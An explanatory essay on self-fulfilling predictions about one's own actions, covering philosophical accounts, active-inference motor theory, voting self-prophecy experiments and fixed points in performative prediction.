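# Self-Fulfilling Predictions About One's Own Actions, and Why Evidence Cannot Choose Between Them

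## What is a self-fulfilling prediction about one's own action?

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that is more likely to come true because somebody makes or believes it. In the familiar cases, other people hear the prediction and act on it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, describes an economist whose worthless theory implies that a sound bank will soon collapse. The economist publishes the finding, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. When people predict their own behaviour, the person who makes the prediction is also the one whose actions make it true or false.

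Suppose someone has just woken up and is lying in bed, somewhat inclined to get up and somewhat inclined to stay. Settling on either expectation would be enough to tip her, so if she comes to expect that she is about to get up, she will get up, and if she comes to expect that she is about to stay, she will stay. Either expectation would be correct if she formed it, even though the two can't both be true.

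Predicting rain is different because her belief doesn't affect the weather. She may believe that it will rain by noon or that it will stay dry, and one of those beliefs will be wrong whichever she holds. According to a 1992 review in the *Philosophical Review* of the philosopher David Velleman's book *Practical Reflection* (1989), a person can get true beliefs by bringing the beliefs into line with the facts, or by bringing the facts into line with the beliefs. Both ways are possible for getting out of bed, but only the first is possible for rain.

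The contrast also affects what a forecaster can ignore. Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, compares a person's forecast of her own decision with an astronomer's forecast of a supernova. Neither forecaster can include the forecast in the data used to derive it. This hardly matters for the astronomer, whose forecast does not affect the star. But a person's forecast of her own decision may influence that decision, so a complete forecast would have to allow for it. Allowing for it gives her a new thought about what she will decide, which may also influence the decision, and so on without end. The conclusion of the argument Oldenquist sets out is that nobody can know her own decision in advance by calculating it from all its causes. People can still predict what they will do, often correctly, without such a calculation.

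### Predictions, evidence and ties

A self-prediction is a prediction about one's own future action, and many are not self-fulfilling. Someone who expects to switch off her alarm and go back to sleep may put the clock across the room so that her prediction will fail. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends this kind of thinking as part of managing oneself, because imperfect agents have to take into account the predictable ways they go wrong. Some philosophers have been suspicious of it because they think a person who predicts her own free actions is evading responsibility for them. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues against a related idea, which it traces to Kant, that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints. Its argument starts from cases in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

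The person in bed can be described in the vocabulary of probability. Call a hypothesis a model if it is detailed enough to predict what one will sense and do next. On the getting-up model, her legs are about to swing out and her feet will meet a cold floor; on the staying model, there will be more warmth and very little movement. Two further terms concern how evidence bears on a hypothesis. The prior is the probability that a hypothesis has before some new piece of evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to that piece of evidence. (In everyday English "likelihood" means the probability of the hypothesis itself, which is a different quantity.)

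Suppose it rains on 30 of every 100 mornings like this one, so the prior for rain is 0.3. The likelihoods are the chances of seeing dark clouds at seven, which are 80 per cent on mornings that turn out rainy and 20 per cent on mornings that stay dry. She looks out at seven and sees dark clouds. Of the 100 mornings, 24 have dark clouds and rain, and 14 have dark clouds and no rain, so the probability of rain given dark clouds is 24/38, or about 0.63. Combining the prior with the likelihoods in this way is a Bayesian update, and she could do it again each time she looks at the sky.

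Her belief changed because the two likelihoods differed. Statisticians express the difference as a ratio, here 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4. As Kopec explains, a ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, one below 1 counts against it, and one of exactly 1 means that the observation is no evidence either way. In his bank example, if publishing the prediction is certain to bring the bank down, the collapse is equally probable whether the economist's theory is true or false. The ratio is then 1, so the collapse gives nobody a reason to believe the theory.

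A tie is a state in which the available evidence gives no reason to rank one of several incompatible hypotheses above another. If the evidence is tied on whether it will rain, another hour of weather will usually break the tie, and by noon she will know. The tie between her two models of what she will do next, get up or stay in bed, is harder to break by observation. The grey light, the warm blanket and the slight headache fit both models. The models predict different actions, but by the time her feet are on the floor there is nothing left to predict. She also can't wait in bed for better evidence, because by waiting she would already be staying in bed.

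In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) says the puzzle arises before the belief is formed. Once a person holds a belief she knows is self-fulfilling, she has excellent evidence that it is true. But while she is still deciding whether to believe it, she can see that she will be correct whatever she believes, so she has no reason to believe the proposition rather than disbelieve it. Reasoning from evidence ordinarily tracks a fact that is independent of the reasoner, but here the truth of the proposition depends on what she believes.

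### How a belief can bear on its own truth

In the bed example, the belief causes what makes it true. Antill defines a belief as self-fulfilling for a particular person in a particular context if, when she believes it in that context, it is true, and true because she believes it. The last condition excludes beliefs that are merely reliable. A very good weather forecaster believes that rain is coming only when it is, so if she believes it will rain, it will. Her belief is still not self-fulfilling, because it depends on the rain and not the other way around.

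Whether a prediction is self-fulfilling also depends on the person and the context. In Antill's example, a tennis player's belief that she will win may help her win if she holds it during the match but have no effect if she holds it some hours earlier. Similarly, the belief "I will get up at seven" may get someone out of bed if they hold it at seven but not if they hold it the night before.

Writers disagree about cases where the event would have happened anyway. Suppose the woman in bed believes she is about to get up, and a fire alarm is about to get her up regardless. For Antill, the belief still counts as self-fulfilling if it would have been enough by itself. Kopec holds that it does not count in the traditional sense, which requires that the prediction would not have come true had it not been made. The belief also does not count if a self-fulfilling prediction must raise the chance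 of what it predicts, and this reading is the more useful one for asking what a prediction contributes to an action.

A belief can make itself true without being anything like a decision. An insomniac who is convinced that he will not fall asleep may lie awake because of that conviction, though he does not intend to. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention*, Velleman defines an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that a person has because she wants it to come true, and that includes the thought that it is such an expectation. The insomniac's expectation does not fit this definition because he wants to fall asleep. So self-fulfilling predictions about oneself include more than plans, even if Velleman is right that they include all plans.

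Some beliefs and statements constitute what they are about rather than cause it. When Ben says "I hereby promise", saying so is the promise, and nothing more has to happen for the statement to be true. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) uses this example to separate two families of theories about decisions. Its character Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On Velleman's theory, Tamsin's decision to go to bed is a belief that she will go to bed, and that belief helps cause her to go. On the theories of James Joyce and Jenann Ismael, her decision is a belief that she decides to go to bed, and having that belief is deciding.

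The difference shows when the action fails. If the person in bed thinks "I am about to get up" but her leg has gone numb and will not hold her, her prediction is false. If she had believed only that she was deciding to get up, that belief would have been true whatever her leg did, if Joyce and Ismael are right. The causal route from thought to act can break, so Fernandes uses "self-fulfilling" only for beliefs that work causally. Predictions about getting up, going to bed or ordering lunch all work this way.

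Predictions can also undermine themselves. In Oldenquist's example, Jones predicts that he will dodge a difficulty as usual, then faces it because he wants to show himself that he can do better. This doesn't require free will. Oldenquist describes a simple machine that can do either x or y. When it is fed a punched card with a prediction of one, it does the other. No prediction fed to the machine can be correct, but an observer who doesn't feed it his card can still predict what it will do.

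In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber describes two cases in which you think a woman can read your mind. In the first, she will snap her fingers if and only if you believe that she will. The prediction that she will snap them is self-fulfilling. Belief and disbelief would each turn out correct, and theoretical rationality seems to leave open which to adopt. In the second case, she will snap her fingers if and only if you do not believe that she will. Here the prediction is strictly self-defeating, and neither yes nor no is an acceptable answer, because believing that she will snap them guarantees that she will not, and disbelieving it guarantees that she will.

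The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a weatherman who warns that a midnight tsunami will cause deaths along the shore. Sightseers who hear him go to the coast to see the wave, and some drown. The announcement succeeds as a prediction because it fails as a warning. It can no more influence the wave than a forecast of rain can influence the rain, but it does change what people do.

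In most real cases, the belief is only one of several influences on the outcome. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reproduces a passage in which William James imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a terrible leap. If the climber is confident, his feet are steadier and he may get across, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling. Even so, confidence will not carry him over a gap three times as wide as any human being can jump. Similarly, Antill mentions that a patient's belief that she will recover may often improve her chances, but is sufficient only if she is otherwise healthy enough. He keeps the term "self-fulfilling" for beliefs that are sufficient to make themselves true.

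On Kopec's preferred definition, which allows for degrees, a prediction is self-fulfilling if spreading it raises the probability of the predicted event. He supports this definition with an example of an election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a fair coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins land in his favor, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 per cent. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, which leads 18 people who had not meant to vote to turn out for Jones. Now Jones's chance is above 99.9 per cent. The announcement has not guaranteed his win, since all ten coins could still favor Smith, but it would be unreasonable to deny that it was self-fulfilling. The definition also extends easily to predictions that a person keeps to herself.

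A belief can raise the probability of an action without creating the predicament of the person in bed. If believing that she will run ten miles before breakfast raises her chance of doing so from one per cent to five, the belief is weakly self-fulfilling and almost certainly false. Her two predictions about the next minute compete on equal terms only because each would be accurate once she held it (mathematicians call such a belief a fixed point). Whether a belief has this property depends on the circumstances. Fernandes notes that if Tamsin had evidence that she was glued to her armchair, or that her motivation for going to bed was very weak, she might no longer know that, if she believed she would go to bed, the belief would come true.

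### The problem and its two origins

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms, described the problem in 2019 while discussing predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and uses its errors to correct itself. He pictured a brain that runs many models at once, including models of what its owner is about to do. He argued that a passive observer will rarely if ever find several models of what is going on equally plausible, because the evidence would have to balance almost exactly by coincidence. Someone who predicts her own actions routinely faces equally plausible models, because such predictions make themselves true. Something other than evidence then has to choose between the models, and Byrnes proposed reward, the signal by which a brain scores outcomes as good or bad.

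Byrnes supported the claim about passive observers with an informal argument and did not count how often such ties arise. He also doubted whether "self-fulfilling" was quite the right label. He described the problem more generally as having many incompatible models, with evidence that never comes to favour one of them. Self-predictions are his main example, but such a tie could in principle arise wherever the observation that would decide between the models never occurs.

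Velleman (1989) had described the same structure in *Epistemic freedom* for a different purpose, which was to explain why people feel free. He defined epistemic freedom as being able "to affirm anyone of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong". A diner who tells the waiter what he will have for lunch is entitled to name whichever dish he likes, since he will have whichever he names. Velleman's explanation depends on a contrast that Holton draws out in his lecture notes, *Free Will XV*. The future is metaphysically open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature do not fix how it will turn out, and epistemically open if they do not fix how one must describe it to describe it correctly. Velleman suggests that people have epistemic openness and mistake it for metaphysical openness, so that the feeling of freedom is compatible with determinism.

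Byrnes's models are equally plausible, whereas Velleman requires only that each prediction would be correct if the person made it, and he allows that her evidence may strongly favor one of them. Suppose that the woman in bed has stayed there on nine of the last ten mornings. A flatmate would have good reason to predict that she will stay. On Velleman's view, she may still predict that she is about to get up, because the prediction would make itself true. Fernandes disputes that this justifies her in forming the belief.

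## Do predictions about one's own actions bring them about?

The example of the woman in bed assumes that she will get up if she expects to. Experiments can test whether real people work like that, and researchers have studied the question at two levels. Neuroscientists study how a movement begins, over fractions of a second, and some think the brain moves a limb by predicting how the movement will feel. Psychologists ask people whether they expect to vote or to volunteer for a charity, and later check whether they did.

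Evidence that predictions produce bodily movement is not evidence that predicting one's own vote makes one more likely to vote, and the reverse is also true. When a person gets out of bed, the signals leaving her brain concern the stretch of particular muscles, and she could not put them into words. She can tell a stranger on the telephone that she expects to vote on Tuesday, and that expectation need not cause any movement until then. Predictions might produce all limb movement even if telling a caller "I'll vote" had no effect on turnout, and such calls might raise turnout even if something other than predictions moved the limbs.

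### Moving by predicting

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James argued that the idea of a movement is enough to start the movement, without an extra act of will, unless another idea opposes it. Hermann Lotze had proposed a similar view in 1852, and this view became known as the ideomotor theory. James gave the example of a man lying in bed on a freezing morning. The man tells himself that he must get up, but the thought of the cold keeps him where he is. Then his mind wanders to the day ahead, and it occurs to him that he can't lie there any longer. Because no thought of the cold opposes this idea, he finds that he has got up.

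Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, describe a mechanism that could make something like this true. It is based on active inference, the theory that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between predictions and sensations. If the woman is about to lift her arm and push the blanket away, her motor cortex sends a prediction down the spinal cord of what the muscles and joints of a rising arm would feel like. Muscle spindles, which respond to stretch, are among the main receptors for proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Because her arm is still lying on the mattress, the spindles in her shoulder signal more stretch than predicted. Circuits in the spinal cord register this difference, called the prediction error, and it excites the motor neurons that make the muscle contract. As the arm rises, the spindles' signals approach the prediction, and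 when they match it, no error is left to drive the muscle. The prediction covers the arm's path and speed as well as its final position.

The last part of this sequence is an ordinary reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the muscle suddenly stretches. Its spindles fire, the motor neurons respond, and the leg kicks, which returns the spindles to their earlier state. Adams and colleagues propose that voluntary movement uses the same loop. The tap creates a mismatch between the prediction and the spindles' signal by changing the signal. In a voluntary movement, they propose, a change in the prediction creates the same kind of mismatch, and the muscle contracts in response.

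The proposal is appealing partly because it gives the brain less to work out. To move a hand to the edge of a blanket, the nervous system has to turn that location into a pattern of muscle contractions. Many patterns would work, but which ones do depends on where the arm starts. If the cortex only has to predict how the arm will feel, the reflexes can handle the contractions, because contracting a muscle changes the signal from the stretch receptors in it.

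The theory also describes how a thought could lead to these signals. According to *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, the belief that one will make a certain movement generates more detailed predictions at each level below it, and the lowest of these act as set points for the reflexes. "I am about to get up" would be near the top of this hierarchy, and the predicted stretch of a thigh muscle would be at the bottom, the level that most of the evidence concerns.

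### Discounting the evidence of lying still

*The Anatomy of Inference* explains that the brain can remove a mismatch between predicted and felt position in two ways. It can update its prediction to match the data from the muscles, or it can use the error to drive a movement that makes the data match the prediction. Updating would keep the woman in bed. Her spindles correctly signal that her arm is on the mattress, and if her brain gave that signal its full weight, it would drop the prediction that the arm is rising, and the arm would stay where it was.

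Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, argue that the brain avoids this by temporarily lowering the precision of its sensory evidence. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a signal the brain treats as noisy has low precision, and an error in that signal has little influence.

A simplified calculation shows why the weighting matters. Suppose the brain expects the hand to be 30 centimetres above the mattress, while the senses put it at 0. The standard method is to average the two figures, weighting each by its precision. If the expectation has a precision of 4 and the senses have a precision of 1, the estimate is (4 × 30 + 1 × 0)/5, or 24 centimetres. If the precisions are swapped, it is (1 × 30 + 4 × 0)/5, or 6 centimetres. With an estimate of 24, the brain goes on predicting something close to a raised arm, and the reflexes have a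 large error to remove, whereas with an estimate of 6, the prediction is little more than a description of an arm lying still.

Brown and colleagues simulated this with a much fuller model. They gave an artificial agent the belief that it was about to produce a force and varied how strongly it discounted its sensations as the force rose. When it discounted them heavily, it produced the force it expected. When it discounted them only a little, the evidence that nothing was happening outweighed the belief and suppressed the movement, a failure they compare to akinesia, the clinical loss of movement. As the discounting increased, the force grew gradually, reaching about half its maximum where belief and sensation carried equal weight. They also connect the model with athletes who "choke" under pressure. Paying close attention to a well-practised movement tends to spoil it, as one would expect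 if attention raises the precision of the sensations that have to be discounted. But the link is loose, since attention could interfere with a skilled movement in other ways.

If predicting a movement produces it, a theory must explain how people can think about getting up without getting up. In *The many faces of precision*, Clark (2013) answers with a proposal from Karl Friston's group that the brain mutes proprioceptive errors while someone imagines an action, but leaves the rest of the prediction running. A person can then picture their feet on the cold floor while staying in bed.

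The anatomy that Adams and colleagues propose allows for both Clark's claim that the brain turns down bodily errors to prevent movement and Brown's seemingly contradictory claim that it turns them down to allow movement. The nervous system compares predicted and felt position in the spinal cord, where the error moves muscles, and again on the way to the sensory cortex, where the error informs perception. The woman needs a strong error in the spinal cord and a weak one in the brain to lift her arm, but a weak spinal error to imagine lifting it.

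So a prediction of movement is not sufficient by itself, even if active inference is right. The same high-level prediction can produce a raised arm or a daydream about one, depending on how much weight the errors carry. James had said that an idea produces its movement unless something opposes it, and the weights now have to explain when that is. The theory also has to explain where the prediction came from. Adams and colleagues set that question aside, and Brown and colleagues simply supplied their agent with its belief. (Active inference has a separate account of how the brain selects a plan.)

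### Commands and forward models

In a rival account, long the more conventional one, prediction has a different role. The brain starts with an intended result and uses an inverse model to work out the muscle activity that would produce it. The motor cortex then sends a command to the muscles. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts the sensations the movement will cause. The brain can use this prediction to keep track of the limb and to tell its own movements from a push by somebody else. In a prominent version called optimal control, the brain chooses commands that minimise a quantity such as effort or jerkiness.

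On either account, the woman's brain predicts that her arm will rise before it does. In active inference, the prediction drives the reflexes that move the arm. In the command account, the command produces both the movement and the prediction, so the prediction would be accurate without helping to cause the movement. Similarly, a concert programme matches what the orchestra plays because somebody chose the pieces beforehand, and the orchestra would play them even without a programme. If the command account is correct, movements don't support the idea that self-predictions fulfil themselves.

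Adams and colleagues proposed an anatomical test of whether the signals running from the motor cortex towards the muscles are predictions or commands. In the visual system, the connections that carry signals up from the eyes are focused and "driving", which means they can make the cells they reach fire. The connections that run back down are more diffuse and mostly adjust how cells respond to their other inputs. Adams and colleagues take the downward connections to carry predictions. They argue that the motor connections should resemble these downward ones if they carry predictions, and should be driving if they carry commands. This is because a command to one muscle should not depend on what the others are doing, while a prediction of what the muscle will feel like has to take into account the position of the whole limb.

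They then reviewed published findings, many of them from monkeys, and concluded that the descending motor connections are mostly of the prediction type. A single nerve fibre from the cortex can branch to the motor neurons of several muscle groups, whereas incoming signals are much more specific. In one experiment, 110 of the 152 motor cortex cells that responded when an experimenter moved a monkey's forelimb responded to only one joint. Another experiment compared the inputs to the primary motor cortex from the premotor cortex, which is above it in the hierarchy, and from a nearby sensory area. The premotor cortex sends more fibres, but stimulating it made only 30 per cent of the recorded cells respond, while the same stimulation of the sensory area made 90 per cent respond. One would expect this if the descending input mainly modulates the cells' activity and the ascending input drives it.

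The fit isn't perfect. In sensory cortex, upward and downward connections tend to start in different layers of cells. In the motor system, both start largely in the same layer, which breaks the rule that the test relies on. Adams and colleagues compare ratios between layers instead. These ratios match the expected pattern in some studies, though a more recent study found no clear difference between neighbouring motor areas. They also admit that the evidence on where the fibres end comes from "an uncomfortably small number of reports". Some cells in the cortex connect directly to motor neurons, particularly those of the hand, and at first sight these cells seem to carry commands. Adams and colleagues suggest that most of them carry predictions of precision instead, which is possible, but this interpretation was made to fit the theory.

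Electrical stimulation provides more direct evidence. When experimenters stimulated a point in a monkey's motor cortex for half a second, the arm moved to a particular place wherever it had started. Reaching that place from different starting points takes different contractions, so the cortex seemed to specify a destination. The method is controversial because such long stimulation is unnatural and can replace the cortex's normal output. In humans, stimulation through the skull also produced different muscle activity depending on whether the wrist was bent or straight. But as Adams and colleagues acknowledge, feedback from the wrist could have changed the cortex's output.

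These results count against the simple view that the cortex sends each muscle a fixed command. They do less to distinguish active inference from the better command theories, since an optimal controller also uses feedback and can issue different commands for different limb positions. They also do not establish that the descending signals are predictions. In threshold control theory, an older relative of active inference, the brain moves the arm to a destination by setting the muscle length at which a reflex begins to act, and that threshold does not represent what will happen.

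The same doubt applies to the resemblance that Slate Star Codex's *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control* finds between these theories and the work of William Powers, who described behaviour as the control of perception. The post suggests that Powers's "set points" and the newer theory's "predictions" are attempts to describe the same thing. But we can explain how a thermostat heats a room to its set point of 20 degrees without supposing that it expects 20 degrees. The word "prediction" is justified only if the brain uses the same signal, or the same model, both to perceive the world and to move. Active inference claims that it does, but a signal that sends an arm to a destination does not prove it.

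People can hardly tickle themselves, which provides a different line of evidence. In a laboratory version, a device presses on someone's finger and the person tries to reproduce the force by pressing on herself. She presses too hard, which suggests that her own push feels weaker than it is. The command account explains this by the forward model, in which the brain predicts the sensation, finds little error, and perceives a weaker force. Brown and colleagues object that people also become less sensitive to touches that an experimenter applies while they are moving, and to some applied as much as 400 milliseconds before they move. A copy of the motor command contains no information about the experimenter's touch, so a forward model could not have predicted it. Brown and colleagues propose instead that the brain discounts sensation generally, including outside touches, to let the movement happen.

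This is a difficulty for an explanation that relies on the forward model alone, but a defender of commands could keep the command and add a second process that dampens all sensation around the time of a movement. Brown and colleagues' simulation closely reproduced the force-matching results, which shows that active inference can account for them, but not that it is the only theory that can.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency*, a 2025 review, treats the forward model as a special case of the predictive model in active inference, which suggests that the theories share a lot. *Active inference and speech motor control*, published in 2026, extends the approach to speech and describes such accounts as still debated even for hand movements, where researchers have studied them most. If active inference is right, the self-fulfilling effect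 is very strong at this level, because a prediction of the movement moves the arm, given a working limb and the right weights; if the command account is right, there is no such effect. The anatomical evidence makes active inference a serious possibility, but it comes largely from researchers who advocate the theory, and no experiment has yet decided between the two accounts.

### Saying what one will do

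Experiments on stated predictions are easier to interpret in one respect, because researchers can check whether people did what they predicted, such as voting. The psychologist S. J. Sherman published one of the first in 1980. It took place on the Indiana University campus, according to *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, 1988). Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Later they received the actual request, as did other people who had made no prediction. Those who had made a prediction were far more likely to agree, although fewer agreed than had said they would. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because people overestimated how helpful they would be and then became more helpful, which made the overestimate less wrong.

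Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tried the method on two actions of greater consequence, registering to vote and voting. In October 1984 they telephoned 62 students at Ohio State University who had not registered for the presidential election, and asked 32 of them whether they expected to register before the deadline. On the evening before the election they telephoned 60 registered students and asked 32 of them whether they expected to vote. The callers drew slips of paper to decide whom to ask. Everyone first answered questions about where and when to register or vote, so both groups had the practical information. The table's registration and voting rates count only the cases that county records confirmed.

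| Action | Predicted they would | Did so after predicting | Did so with no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to collect for charity (Sherman) | 49% | 31% | 4% |
| Registering to vote (Greenwald and colleagues) | 69% | 16% | 7% |
| Voting (Greenwald and colleagues) | 100% | 81% | 57% |

The difference in registration was not statistically significant, and the difference in voting was barely so. Of the 32 students who made a prediction, 26 voted, compared with 16 of the 28 who did not. If just one of those 26 had not voted, the result would have missed the usual threshold on the test that Greenwald and colleagues used. The data are compatible with an effect of roughly 1 to 47 percentage points. Greenwald and colleagues noted that the result became marginal under a standard correction for small samples, and they listed other reasons for caution. The callers had taken the students' full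 names and told them that someone might call back, and the students had only a day to forget what they had said.

They also suggested why predictions might have affected voting more than registration. The unregistered students may have cared less about registering, or known less about how to do it. Only 69 per cent predicted that they would register, whereas every student in the voting experiment predicted that they would vote.

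All the students who were asked predicted that they would vote. Because the callers assigned students at random, nearly all of the 28 who were not asked would presumably have said the same. Some of them probably already expected to vote, yet only 57 per cent of the group were recorded as voting. The experiment varied whether students stated a prediction, not what they predicted. Telling a caller the night before the election that she would vote made a student think about voting, and it was something like a promise to a person who knew her name. Either could have led her to vote even if her belief that she would vote had no effect.

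Researchers have proposed several explanations. Sherman thought that people who predict an action imagine themselves doing it and connect it with reasons for doing it, which makes it easier to carry out. This is at least similar to James's idea, since picturing the action helps to cause it. According to UCI News' *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016), Eric Spangenberg's team at the University of California, Irvine, appeals to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of behaving in a way that conflicts with one's values. Being reminded of voting makes this discomfort salient, and a person can relieve it by voting or by persuading herself that voting doesn't matter much. On this explanation, being asked the question produces the effect, and the prediction is only the person's answer.

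Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the voting experiment with a larger group more typical of the American electorate and found no evidence of the effect. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, they telephoned registered Democrats and Republicans in a New England town of about 50,000 people on the Sunday and Monday before the presidential primary of March 2000. As in the original, the callers first checked that people knew where and when to vote. They then drew cards to decide what to ask.

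Greenwald and colleagues had also asked the Ohio students who said they would vote for their most important reason for voting, so giving a reason might have produced the effect. To separate the two, the new experiment by Smith and colleagues asked one group for a prediction, another for a reason and a third for both, while a control group answered only two demographic questions. Turnout did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Smith and colleagues also used records from five earlier general elections to check whether the prediction question affected only people who voted sometimes, but it made no difference to them either.

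A null result in one town can't rule out a small effect. People may also feel less obliged to vote in a primary than in a presidential election, and Greenwald and colleagues had already suspected that the effect depends on how desirable the action seems. Still, the replication used almost the same timing and procedure with more people, and should have detected an effect close to 24 percentage points. It is better evidence than the original study about what happens when researchers ask ordinary voters to predict whether they will vote.

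The average across many behaviours is more favourable. According to UCI News, a 2016 meta-analysis by Spangenberg and colleagues covered 104 studies, with more than two million participants, from nearly 40 years of research on what psychologists now call the question-behaviour effect. They concluded that asking people about a behaviour can produce consistent and significant changes in what they do. "Significant" here means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. In a single experiment with two groups of a million people each, where about half acted, a difference of one-seventh of a percentage point would be significant. Pooling 104 studies is more complicated, but with so many participants it can still reveal effects too small for anyone to notice in her own life.

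There is also reason to expect the published average to be too high. With groups the size of those in the Ohio voting experiment, a difference must be about 23 percentage points to count as significant. If asking people for a prediction raises turnout by 3 points, most experiments of that size would find no significant effect, and any that found a significant increase would overstate the effect more than sevenfold. If journals prefer significant results, these overestimates get published and nonsignificant ones do not. A meta-analysis that averages the published studies will also be biased unless it corrects for this, and a correction can only estimate how many results are missing. Large trials with a single planned outcome are therefore more informative.

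Even an effect that survives all this would be only half of what the example of the bed requires. For the woman to face two equally good predictions, expecting to stay in bed must keep her there, just as expecting to get up makes her get up. Nobody in the Ohio voting experiment predicted that they would not vote, so it can't show whether such a prediction keeps people at home. Sherman's experiment is little more informative. About half of the people he asked predicted that they would refuse, but his overall rates don't show how those people then behaved. If predicting a refusal had made people refuse, everyone who agreed would have come from the other half, and at most about 63 per cent of that half could have agreed.

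Surveys suggest that predicting that one won't vote does little to prevent one from voting. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote* reports that a meaningful fraction of people who say they will vote do not, and a large fraction of those who say they won't vote do. Frequent voters are more accurate when they predict that they will vote, and infrequent voters when they predict that they won't. In both groups, the predictions that come true are mostly those that match what the person has done before. This is what one would expect if people's predictions about their own voting, like forecasts of rain, mostly come true because they fit an existing pattern. But predictions might still have some influence, with habit simply being stronger.

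Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, say of "self-fulfilling self-prediction" only that predicting one will follow through "may" make one more likely to do so. The evidence supports about that much. Asking people to predict whether they will do something they already approve of can make them more likely to do it, but the effect is usually small and sometimes absent, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the prediction itself. Some stated predictions are probably self-fulfilling on Kopec's definition, which requires only a rise in probability, but few come close to making themselves true.

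The woman's thought that she is about to get up falls between the cases that researchers have studied. It is a conscious belief, like a voter's, but it concerns the next few seconds, so she has little time to forget it or change her mind. It is also far more general than a signal about the stretch of her thigh muscles. The link from such a thought to such a signal is the part of active inference with the least direct support. An experiment to test this link would have to change what people expect to do in the next moment without changing what they want to do, which is difficult because people usually expect to do what they want.

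## Why does passive evidence leave rival self-predictions tied?

Suppose the woman's expectations settle whether she gets up. Then nothing she notices while lying in bed will help her decide what to expect, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. When evidence comes in, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. On the cloudy morning described earlier, a likelihood ratio of 4 turned odds of 3 to 7 on rain into 12 to 7.

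Her two self-predictions can replace rain and no rain in the same calculation. The grey light and the warm blanket are as probable if she is about to get up as if she is about to stay. The ratio is 1, so the odds stay where they started, whether that was even or 3 to 1. More observations of the same kind don't help, because each one also multiplies the odds by 1.

Evidence distinguishes the two models only after she has adopted one of them. The staying model assigned almost no probability to feeling a cold floor, so when she feels it, she has very strong evidence for the getting-up model. But she feels the floor because she adopted that model. Had she adopted the staying model, she would have gone on feeling the blanket, which would have been strong evidence for staying. She could have worked out in advance that the evidence would support whichever model she adopted, so it can't show her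 that she adopted the right one.

This argument treats belief as all or nothing and assumes that it fully determines the act. But people usually expect things with some degree of confidence, and their expectations only make an act more or less likely. We need the response function to account for this.

### Which beliefs are accurate once held

Let p be the probability that she gives to getting up in the next minute, and f(p) the chance that she will get up, given that she believes p. The following curve is an invention, since nobody has measured one for a real person:

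f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³)

If she is certain that she will stay, there is still a 10 per cent chance that she gets up, perhaps because she needs the bathroom. If she is certain that she will get up, the chance is 90 per cent. The chance rises between these two values along an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle.

Her belief is accurate when f(p) = p, which for this curve happens at about 0.146, exactly 0.5 and about 0.854. All three beliefs are calibrated, meaning that she gets up as often as she predicts. When she believes 0.146, for example, she gets up about 14.6 per cent of the time. Someone who compared her forecasts with her behaviour for years would find no error in any of the three.

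The fixed points differ in what happens when her belief is slightly off. If she believes her chance of getting up is 0.7, her actual chance is about 0.73. If she notices this and revises her belief to 0.73, the chance becomes 0.75, and further revisions raise it to 0.854. If she starts at 0.3, the same process takes her through 0.27 and 0.25 down to 0.146. Near a fixed point, each revision multiplies a small error by the slope of the curve. The slope is 0.6 at the outer two points, so errors shrink and those points are stable. At the middle point it is 1.2, so errors grow and the point is unstable. A forum post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, gives an everyday example in which a person who thinks she can improve practises and becomes competent, while one who thinks she can't gets worse, so both predictions come true.

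Computer scientists study the same structure as performative prediction, in which a forecast changes what it forecasts. If a bank lends according to a formula, for example, applicants adjust what they report to suit it. The bank may then fit a new formula to the new data, and applicants adjust again. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, explain that a model is performatively stable if this retraining gives back the same model. For a single probability, that means f(p) = p.

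Whether there is more than one such point depends on how strong the feedback is. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that there is exactly one if f always damps a change in the forecast, so that its slope stays below 1. The Ohio voting experiment gives a rough illustration. Suppose, generously, that a student certain she would not vote had a 57 per cent chance of voting, a student certain she would vote had an 81 per cent chance, and the chance rose evenly in between. Then f(p) = 0.57 + 0.24p, and the only accurate belief is 0.75. Expecting to vote would be self-fulfilling on Kopec's definition, but there would be no tie, because a student who kept revising her forecast would reach 0.75 from any starting point.

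The same threshold appears in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which concerns forecasts given as a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time. With feedback of strength L, a forecaster who wants the range to stay reliable after repeated retraining needs roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as without feedback, which is four times as much when L is 0.5 and a hundred times as much when L is 0.9. When L is 1 or above, no procedure can guarantee a range that is both reliable and informative.

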